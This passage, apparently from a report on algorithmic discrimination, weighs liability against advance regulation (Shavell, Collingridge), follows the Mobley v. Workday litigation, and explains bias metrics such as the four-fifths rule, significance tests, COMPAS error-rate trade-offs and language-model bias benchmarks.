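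Participants disagreed much more about algorithms that explicitly favoured groups that have historically suffered discrimination. In hiring, liberals trusted such an algorithm more than conservatives did. In bail decisions, non-white participants trusted it more than white participants did. A company that corrects a disparity by openly giving one group an advantage may therefore gain some people's trust and lose others'. Changing what the system predicts, as researchers did with the hospital software, might be less divisive, but the experiments did not test that.

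Prejudice by human decision makers can also make algorithms more attractive. Bigman, Yam and colleagues found in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* that people favoured algorithms more when the researchers drew attention to the threat of inequality. Someone who expects a doctor to be biased may prefer software despite doubts about it.

### When trust is worth having

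The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to place trust well, which sometimes means withholding it. Dutch citizens who believed the tax administration's statements in 2017 were mistaken, and those who stopped trusting it after 2019 were responding sensibly to evidence. Public distrust also helped bring about an inquiry and compensation. On this view, the discrimination and the false statements did the damage, and the loss of trust was not a further harm.

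This objection is persuasive when people distrust only the institution responsible. It is less persuasive when distrust spreads to institutions that have done nothing wrong, or when families give up benefits they need. Longoni and colleagues' findings suggest that distrust could spread in this way, which would give careful agencies a reason to want safeguards on careless ones.

The objection is also a reason not to adopt safeguards mainly to reassure people. When Lima and colleagues told participants that the bail algorithm treated everyone equally, trust rose by 0.88 points, although participants had no way to check the statement. Human review can also make people more trusting without making decisions much fairer. In one study by Longoni and colleagues, participants who had read about a failure thought a second algorithm more likely to make mistakes than a second human official, but this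 difference disappeared when the researchers said a person would make the final decision. Staff at the Dutch benefits office checked the applications its model selected but could not see why it had selected them. The doctors in the hospital study saw patients' full records and still corrected very little of the disparity.

To deserve trust, an agency has to let outsiders discover its failures. It has to publish unfavourable test results as well as favourable ones, answer independent investigators accurately, and be prepared to abandon a system, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model. Some of these steps may lower trust at first, so an agency that judges its safeguards by opinion polls will be tempted to skip them.

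## Preventing harm before release compared with suing afterwards

Evidence that discriminatory systems do real harm isn't enough to show that the law should require safeguards in advance, because a company or agency that never tests its system may still be sued over it. Governments leave many harms to lawsuits. Supermarkets, for example, mop up spills partly because a customer who slips can sue, even though no inspector checks every aisle. Anyone who wants employers to test hiring software before using it has to explain why the threat of a lawsuit would not work as well.

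### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) compared two ways of controlling risk. Under liability, people who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Under safety regulation, people who might cause harm must take precautions beforehand. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause the harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to administer.

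Companies often know more about their own activities than officials do, which favours liability because it lets them choose their own precautions. With a hiring screen, however, no one has all the relevant information. The developer knows how the model works, the employer knows who applied and where it set the cut-off, and a rejected applicant knows only that she didn't get an interview. Shavell (2008) adds in *Liability for Accidents* that liability makes use of what victims know, so it works well when they can see how the harm came about. A pedestrian knows that a car hit him, but a job applicant can't tell whether software, a recruiter or a stronger rival kept her from getting an interview.

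Software can also harm more people than its maker could compensate. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in under five years, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). If, hypothetically, 1% of those rejections were unlawful and each cost the applicant $1,000, the damages would come to $11 billion. A start-up with a popular product would go bankrupt before paying that much.

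Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one formula. A company facing only liability will choose its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the probability of harm after that spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the size of the harm and y is the amount the company can pay. To minimise the total cost to everyone, it should minimise x + p(x) × h instead. The two formulas agree only if victims always sue and the company can always pay in full.

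Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vendor's hiring screen has a bias that would cost applicants $10 million in lost pay. A $400,000 test would cut that chance to 5%. The test is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected total cost from $2 million to $900,000, including the price of the test. But suppose applicants have only a 20% chance of discovering the bias and suing, and always win if they do. Without the test, the vendor expects to pay $400,000 in damages (20% × 20% × $10 million). With the test, it expects to pay $500,000, of which $100,000 is damages. The vendor therefore saves money by not testing, and would do so unless the chance of a lawsuit exceeded about 27%.

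Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages. If one case in five leads to a lawsuit, damages of five times the harm make the vendor's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. This doesn't work if the vendor can't pay $50 million. American law also doesn't provide for multiplied damages in this kind of claim. Under the main federal employment statute, people who prove disparate impact can recover lost pay but not punitive damages.

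Regulation has a different weakness because, in Shavell's model, officials cannot distinguish one company's risk from another's, so they set a single standard that suits the average. If they required the $400,000 test from everyone, a vendor whose tool could do only $1 million of harm would have to run it to prevent just $150,000 of expected harm. Shavell found that it is usually best to combine a modest standard for everyone with the threat of lawsuits, which makes riskier companies do more. But if lawsuits are too unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, prevention has to rely on regulation alone.

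Lawsuits cost less to administer than rules, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until harm occurs, whereas every company has to comply with a rule. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. An applicant who has lost a few thousand dollars will struggle to find a lawyer unless many others join the claim.

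Shavell concluded that societies were broadly right to rely on lawsuits for typical accidents and on direct regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. A biased hiring screen resembles factory pollution more than a road accident, because many people may each lose a little and be unable to trace the cause. But officials can measure smoke with the same instrument at every factory, while the effect of a hiring screen depends on each employer's applicants and cut-off.

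### Collingridge's dilemma

The regulator in Shavell's model knows the range of risks that companies pose, but with a new technology even that may be unknown. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but people cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car, which a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought was a problem mainly because of the dust it raised from untarred roads.

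Automated decisions can present both difficulties. The disparity in Lambrecht and Tucker's job advertisement appeared only once the advertisement was running. And an employer that has dismissed its recruiters and built its hiring around a vendor's scores cannot easily stop using those scores. The software may be fairly easy to change, as the new target for the hospital algorithm showed, but correcting it does not make up for the care that patients missed.

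Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options that let them detect mistakes quickly and correct them easily, rather than try harder to predict the future. An employer could, for instance, store every score and outcome, keep some experienced recruiters, and refuse contracts that make it costly to switch vendors. It has to take these steps at the start, though none requires a forecast of what will go wrong. The dilemma is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single test before release, but it doesn't favour waiting for lawsuits, which usually come late.

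### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley filed his complaint in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 February 2023. His first obstacle was that Workday, the software company he was suing, had never considered employing him. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed him to revise it. In July she rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent.

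According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the judge reasoned that if the law treated software differently from a human decision-maker, employers could delegate discriminatory screening to a vendor's program and the vendor would escape liability. Many vendors would still not count as agents under this reasoning. For example, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be liable, because it had no part in the choice. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part in the choice by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

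In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, which let Mobley invite others to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They do not have to show that they were qualified for every job, because the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms. At this stage the judge decided only whether the allegations were plausible, not whether the tools disadvantaged older people.

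Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to their lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026). Workday had warned that notices could reach hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people joined.

Mobley's lawyers caused some of the delay. The *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) criticised them for doing little to gather evidence. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded documents from any of those customers by January 2026. The judge questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

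The evidence was also hard to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday for that data.

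Workday has had less success challenging the legal basis of the case. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considered the ruling unsurprising. In July the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately. On 22 June the judge had also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even from applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also held that a vendor's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable.

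On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse a class action on the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each applicant will have to sue alone.

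By then the case will be four years old. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the applicants still lack the data to measure its effect by age. If the software turns out to be fair, an independent test before release could have spared Workday much of the litigation as well.

### Objections to acting early

Opponents of new requirements can cite the same case. A theory of discrimination that the Supreme Court accepted in 1971 now covers AI vendors without a new statute. Existing law judges companies by results, so they can choose the cheapest way to avoid discriminating, and those whose tools do no harm pay little. The threat of large claims also seems to encourage testing, since Workday tested its tools and its lawyers used the results.

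But rejected applicants cannot see those results. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay confidential. Confidentiality can encourage testing, because a company that feared having to disclose bad results might not test at all. But it also makes a successful lawsuit less likely, which weakens the incentive the objection relies on. A duty to file results with a regulator might help, as bank supervisors' scrutiny seems to have done with lenders. The magistrate judge protected Workday's data partly because the company had not submitted them to a regulatory body.

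Another objection, which follows from Collingridge's dilemma, is that developers cannot predict before release how an employer will set its cut-off, who will apply, or what competing advertisers will bid. A test that omits these factors may give false confidence, and a company that passes it may stop looking for problems. This objection holds for harms that depend on how people use a system, but other faults are already present in the data or the target variable. For example, the manufacturer of the hospital software could have used stored records to check the software for bias before selling it.

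Compliance costs are a more practical concern. A large vendor can employ a team of auditors, but a small one may have to give up a useful product, leaving the market to larger competitors. Small employers may also have too few applicants for a reliable test. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by scaling the requirement to the number of people a system affects and placing most of it on developers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so the $400,000 test in the earlier example would cost about $35 per organisation. This is only a partial solution, because a developer's test cannot cover every employer's applicants and cut-off, and it does little to help a small developer with an untried product.

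Delaying a release can also harm people. Recruiters, loan officers and judges made these decisions before software did, and field experiments have repeatedly found that employers favour applicants with white-sounding names. If a tool would treat people better than the current process does, each month of testing keeps the worse process in use for longer.

The best-known evidence for this argument concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City records to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, which is known as the selective labels problem. They addressed it partly by comparing stricter and more lenient judges who were assigned similar cases.

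For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another, similar 100. The researchers can let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. The lenient judge released all 80, so the researchers know their outcomes and can compare the algorithm's choices with the strict judge's. In the study's simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

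*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the broader argument that algorithms can help detect discrimination as well as be a source of it. A manager accused of bias can give a plausible reason for each decision, and may sincerely believe it. Nobody can rerun the interview with an applicant of another race, but an investigator can run a paired audit on an algorithm and examine its training data and target variable.

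Both works support careful use of algorithms more than hurried release. The bail results are simulations, and real judges can ignore a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by the economist Megan Stevenson (2018), found that when Kentucky required judges to consider such scores, releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Judges may also care about more than whether a defendant misses court. More importantly, the objection assumes that the new tool is better than the people it would replace, and an employer can't know that without testing it. The bail researchers had to compare their algorithm with judges before they could claim any benefit.

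*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* also limits its optimism to cases where rules require companies to keep records and let investigators examine them. In *Mobley*, the applicants could not get Workday's test results or its customers' data from the company. An algorithm is easier to examine than a person only for someone who has access to it. The worry about delay is still a good reason to set deadlines for tests and to compare each tool with current practice, since a tool with some bias may be better than a more biased recruiter.

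### Where early action helps most

The argument for acting before release is strongest when a system affects many people who cannot see how it treats them, and when existing records would reveal the fault. The hospital software meets these conditions. Patients had little chance of learning that a score had kept them out of a programme, and no court could restore a year of missed care. The argument is also strong for models that select families for welfare investigations, because a family can fall into debt long before it wins an appeal.

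The case for prevention before release is somewhat weaker for hiring screens. Suing is hard because applicants rarely know why they were rejected and their individual losses are often small. But a developer's test reveals only part of what will happen at each employer, so testing has to continue once the employer starts using the tool. Advertising systems depend so much on live competition that monitoring after release matters more than any test beforehand.

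The argument for guardrails before deployment is weakest for a system that affects few people, gives them reasons they can check, and lets them reverse a mistake quickly. A small firm that uses software to assign parking spaces, for example, can probably rely on complaints. Its employees will know who got the spaces, and the firm can change the list the next day.

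## Measuring disparities before release

A team that tests a system for bias has to decide which groups to compare, which outcome to measure, which metric to use and how large a disparity to accept. Suppose a vendor is about to release a tool that screens applicants for warehouse jobs. Its team could compare men with women, or older women with everyone else. It could count everyone who passes the screen, or only those who would do the job well. Any of these choices can change whether the tool passes the test, so the team should record them before it sees the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) warns against "threshold-shopping", in which a team adjusts its limits afterwards until the tool passes.

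### The four-fifths rule

The most familiar metric in hiring is the selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio:

ratio = selection rate of one group / highest selection rate of any group.

In the earlier example, a tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, a ratio of 67%. That is below the 80% threshold for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

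The guidelines qualify this rule. According to the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. Under the guidelines, agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, so they may miss a disparity in a screening tool if later interviews offset it.

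Writers on algorithms sometimes treat the four-fifths rule as the law itself. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact, while *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects equating the rule with the law in its title. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that the rule also significantly influenced the practices of companies selling hiring assessments.

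A tool that passes nearly everyone can satisfy the four-fifths rule while rejecting one group far more often than another. If it passes 99% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants, the ratio of the pass rates is 97%, well above the rule's 80% threshold. But it rejects 4% of Black applicants and 1% of white applicants, so Black applicants are four times as likely to be rejected.

The Boston police department tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The pass rate for Black officers and cadets was 99% of the rate for white ones, but their failure rate was nearly five times as high. Those who sued denied using cocaine and argued that the test was less reliable for hair types common among Black people. A trial judge found the difference in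 pass rates too small to matter.

The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) overturned that decision. The judges imagined a department that fired 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. Since 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, the department would satisfy the four-fifths rule. A department that gave a raise to 1% of white officers and 0.6% of Black officers would fail it, although it had harmed far fewer people. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the same court accepted that the hair test was job-related, but held that a jury could find that Boston's police department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, which was to follow up each positive result with random urine tests.

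The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the main employment discrimination statute. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines and expected to do so in November 2026. It had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Supreme Court has only ever treated the ratio as a rough check, and employers can still use it that way.

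### Telling a disparity from chance

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of passing. If 20 men and 20 women apply, one sex's pass rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time by chance. With 1,000 of each, this will almost never happen. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule can miss many real cases of discrimination and can also wrongly flag fair practices as discriminatory a substantial part of the time.

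A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants with selection rates s₁ and s₂, and an overall rate s, the usual calculation is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

The denominator is the typical size of a gap due to luck alone. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because luck alone produces a value that extreme only about 5% of the time. If a tool passes 6 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 20 Black applicants, z is about 0.7, so luck is a plausible explanation. If it passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio of pass rates is still 67%, but z is about 5.2, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. In the Boston case, the gap over eight years was more than seven standard deviations.

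With a very large sample, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The First Circuit gave the example of a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million tosses. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a job position in the pymetrics records as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 80% and the gap was statistically significant. The First Circuit, by contrast, declined to require plaintiffs to prove that a gap is large as well as significant, because it knew of no principled way to decide how large is large enough.

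A team also can't infer that a tool is fair from finding no significant gap, since the test may have been too small to detect one. Huang and Hooker recommend choosing a tolerable gap in advance and checking whether the evidence places the true gap within it. If the limit is 5 percentage points, a tool passes when the plausible range for its gap is 1 to 3 points and fails when the range is 7 to 11. If the range is 2 to 12, the team can't tell and needs more cases. This puts the burden on the company to show that its system is fair, so it can't pass by testing too few people.

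### Testing prices

An insurer quotes everyone a price, so there is no selection rate to compare. The usual test compares premiums for customers who differ in race but have similar driving records and other legitimate risk factors. Analysts fit an equation that predicts the price from those factors and from race, then check whether the predicted price still differs by race when the other factors are the same.

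Huang and Hooker found an error in how analysts usually estimate the uncertainty of the result. The standard formula assumes that prices vary randomly, but pricing software normally gives the same customer the same quote every time. The apparent random error comes from approximating a complicated pricing formula with a simple one. Correcting for this in the Illinois car insurance data raised or lowered the estimated uncertainty by a factor of up to 2.6.

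The correction mattered most in the test for proxies. The usual formula treats the equations with and without race as independent, but both use the same prices, so their errors are correlated, and ignoring this overstates the uncertainty. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers, while the corrected one found a statistically significant shift at all of them, and at 16 the shift exceeded the study's threshold. Whether a company passes could therefore depend on the formula and on how large a shift the regulator tolerates.

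### The COMPAS dispute

Selection rates and average prices don't show whether a system makes worse mistakes about one group than about another. The best-known argument about such mistakes concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

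Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race, so a judge could read a score of seven the same way for everyone.

ProPublica and Northpointe used different denominators. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people who had been flagged reoffended. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's test must have unequal error rates.

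### Why the metrics conflict

The result follows from four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

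In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which gives pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV false flags in total. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the right side of the equation differs only in p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ. For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%.

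| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of those who reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

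The developer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 17%, but this would create another disparity. If it kept the PPV at 0.6, the tool would miss 74% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of Group B's. If it could instead keep the false negative rates equal, 78% of flagged defendants in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in Group B, so judges who treated all flagged defendants alike would overlook a difference in risk between the groups.

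Better predictions reduce the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, so the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6. The conflict between metrics therefore doesn't justify a gap that a more accurate tool would have narrowed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if one of these exceptions approximately holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to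 scores from a panel of experts.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raises the false positive rate in the formula.

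We therefore cannot conclude from ProPublica's figures that COMPAS treated equally risky defendants differently, or from Northpointe's that it was fair. Both analyses also relied on records of new offences. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, those records exaggerate the difference in reoffending rates, and a tool calibrated to them can still overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose.

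### Choosing a metric

Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so a team cannot choose a fairness measure by mathematics alone. It can still justify its choice by considering how mistakes affect people.

When a flag leads to punishment, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, which is a good reason to compare false positive rates. The false negative rate matters more when a flag leads to help, as with the hospital software, because people lose out when the tool overlooks them. Chouldechova mentions a risk score in the federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score can benefit the person who receives it. The same numbers could support different conclusions about that score and about COMPAS.

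Calibration matters most when people act on the score itself, as a lender does in setting an interest rate. Comparing selection rates makes sense when the team distrusts the records of who deserved what, because the comparison doesn't use those records. It is also the first comparison made under American employment law. Huang and Hooker warn that if a company tests a different criterion from the one its regulator enforces, its findings may be irrelevant to whether it complies.

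Some metrics are also impossible to compute before release. An employer can always count who passes a screen, but it usually can't calculate error rates because it doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem).

A company could abuse its freedom to choose a metric by picking the one that makes its product look best. It can guard against suspicion of this by committing to a main metric in advance, explaining whose mistakes that metric reflects, and publishing its results on the others.

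### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require the team to know each person's group, and often it does not. US law, for example, generally bars lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. One of them lives in a district that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each share by the corresponding figure for the district gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white. The estimated probability that this person is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group.

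Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and a quarter of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the measured selection rates will be 27.5% and 22.5%. The measured ratio is then 82% instead of 67%, so the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

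The method's mistakes may not be random, however. If it tends to classify poor white applicants as Black, and the tool rejects poor applicants more often, the estimate can exaggerate the racial gap. Such estimates are better for deciding where to investigate than for declaring a tool fair.

### Europe's exception for sensitive data

In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a company may be unable to use the data that would reveal discrimination. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already had an exception for this purpose in Article 10(5). *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examined that exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act, and the new rule has applied since 27 July 2026.

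Article 4a of the EU AI Act exceptionally allows developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, limit its reuse and not share it with other parties. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

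The amendment extends the exception, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, where a bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a broader permission. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised keeping the strict test, the National Law Review reported. Legislators restored it, according to the law firm Cooley.

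The exception removes a legal obstacle, but a company still has to persuade people to disclose their ethnicity. The deletion rule may also make it harder to repeat a test on the next version of a system. Companies could already test for disparities by sex and age under ordinary data protection rules, because neither is a special category of data. Extending the exception to deployers and other systems does not require companies to test for disparities.

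### Combined groups and unrepresentative tests

A system can treat each sex and each race equally on average and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of applicants from four groups, passing 50% of Black men and of white women but only 30% of Black women and of white men. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants each pass 40% of the time, so separate tests of sex and race find no disparity, even though Black women pass only 60% as often as white women.

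Testing every combination of characteristics leaves fewer people in each group and raises the risk of false alarms. Two sexes, five racial groups and two age bands make 20 groups. With 1,000 applicants, each group would average 50 people, enough to detect only large gaps. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a fair tool, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but then they will miss more real disparities. A team with limited data may do better to choose in advance the combinations it has most reason to worry about.

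The test data may also differ from real use. For example, suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If an employer's cut-off passes 84% of the higher-scoring group, the selection-rate ratio is 90%. If it passes 50% of that group, the ratio is 76%, and if it passes only 2%, the ratio is about 47%. The tool therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule for an employer with many vacancies but fails it badly for one with few. A developer that doesn't know its customers' cut-offs should test the whole range they might use.

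### Benchmarks for language models

Developers of general-purpose language models cannot test every use, so they often rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. A widely used benchmark for social bias is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Its questions cover stereotypes about characteristics such as age, disability, race and religion.

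A BBQ passage might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, followed by a question about who was uncomfortable using the phone. In the ambiguous version, the passage does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "not enough information". The other version adds a sentence that settles the question, sometimes against the stereotype. A model fails this version if it follows the stereotype despite the evidence, or if it still chooses "not enough information".

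For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where the share includes only answers that name one of the people. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 ambiguous questions correctly and follows the stereotype in 17 of its 20 mistakes. The score is 0.02 × (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 0.014, or 1.4% on a scale where 100% is the worst possible. The model rarely guesses, but when it does, it nearly always follows the stereotype. Someone who read only the overall score could miss this.

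Companies report such results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In 2025 the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both reported that the models answered more than 90% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. With scores this high, the benchmark does little to distinguish good models from better ones. The questions have also been public since 2022, so models may have been trained on them.

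A high benchmark score shows that a model can avoid some well-known stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show whether the model ranks real applicants fairly, which is what an employer needs to know. Törnberg's experiments showed that models can favour Black names slightly and still penalise African American English heavily. A deployed tool also has its own instructions, ranking method and employer-set cut-off, none of which the developer's benchmark includes.

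*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests language models as agents that take actions as well as answer questions, which is closer to real use. It submits matched profiles under names that suggest different groups. In 33 of its 34 comparisons, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher was above 80%. The exception was a hiring test in which a Claude Sonnet model selected 50% of profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 77%. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so the paper presents this result as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding about any deployed system.

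### Automated tests at each release

Doing paired audits by hand is too slow for companies that update their software often. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to automate them. One model writes résumés with no personal details, then adds signals of sex, age, disability, language and distance from work to versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same. A matching system ranks the résumés, and the program calculates nine metrics.

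The résumés come from both suitable and unsuitable candidates. If a vendor tested only suitable ones, it could pass by raising the scores of everyone with a particular characteristic, and the test would not show that the tool was also raising the scores of unsuitable candidates with that characteristic.

The team demonstrated the method on five jobs with 100 candidates each, in one neutral version and nine altered ones. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four produced warnings that needed investigation and none failed. One warning concerned the version describing older women with a disability. Their scores hardly changed on average, but candidates moved up or down by about five places out of 100. Small changes in score can matter to someone close to the shortlist cut-off. The other three warnings concerned the general quality of the rankings, and one arose in the neutral version, so it had nothing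 to do with bias.

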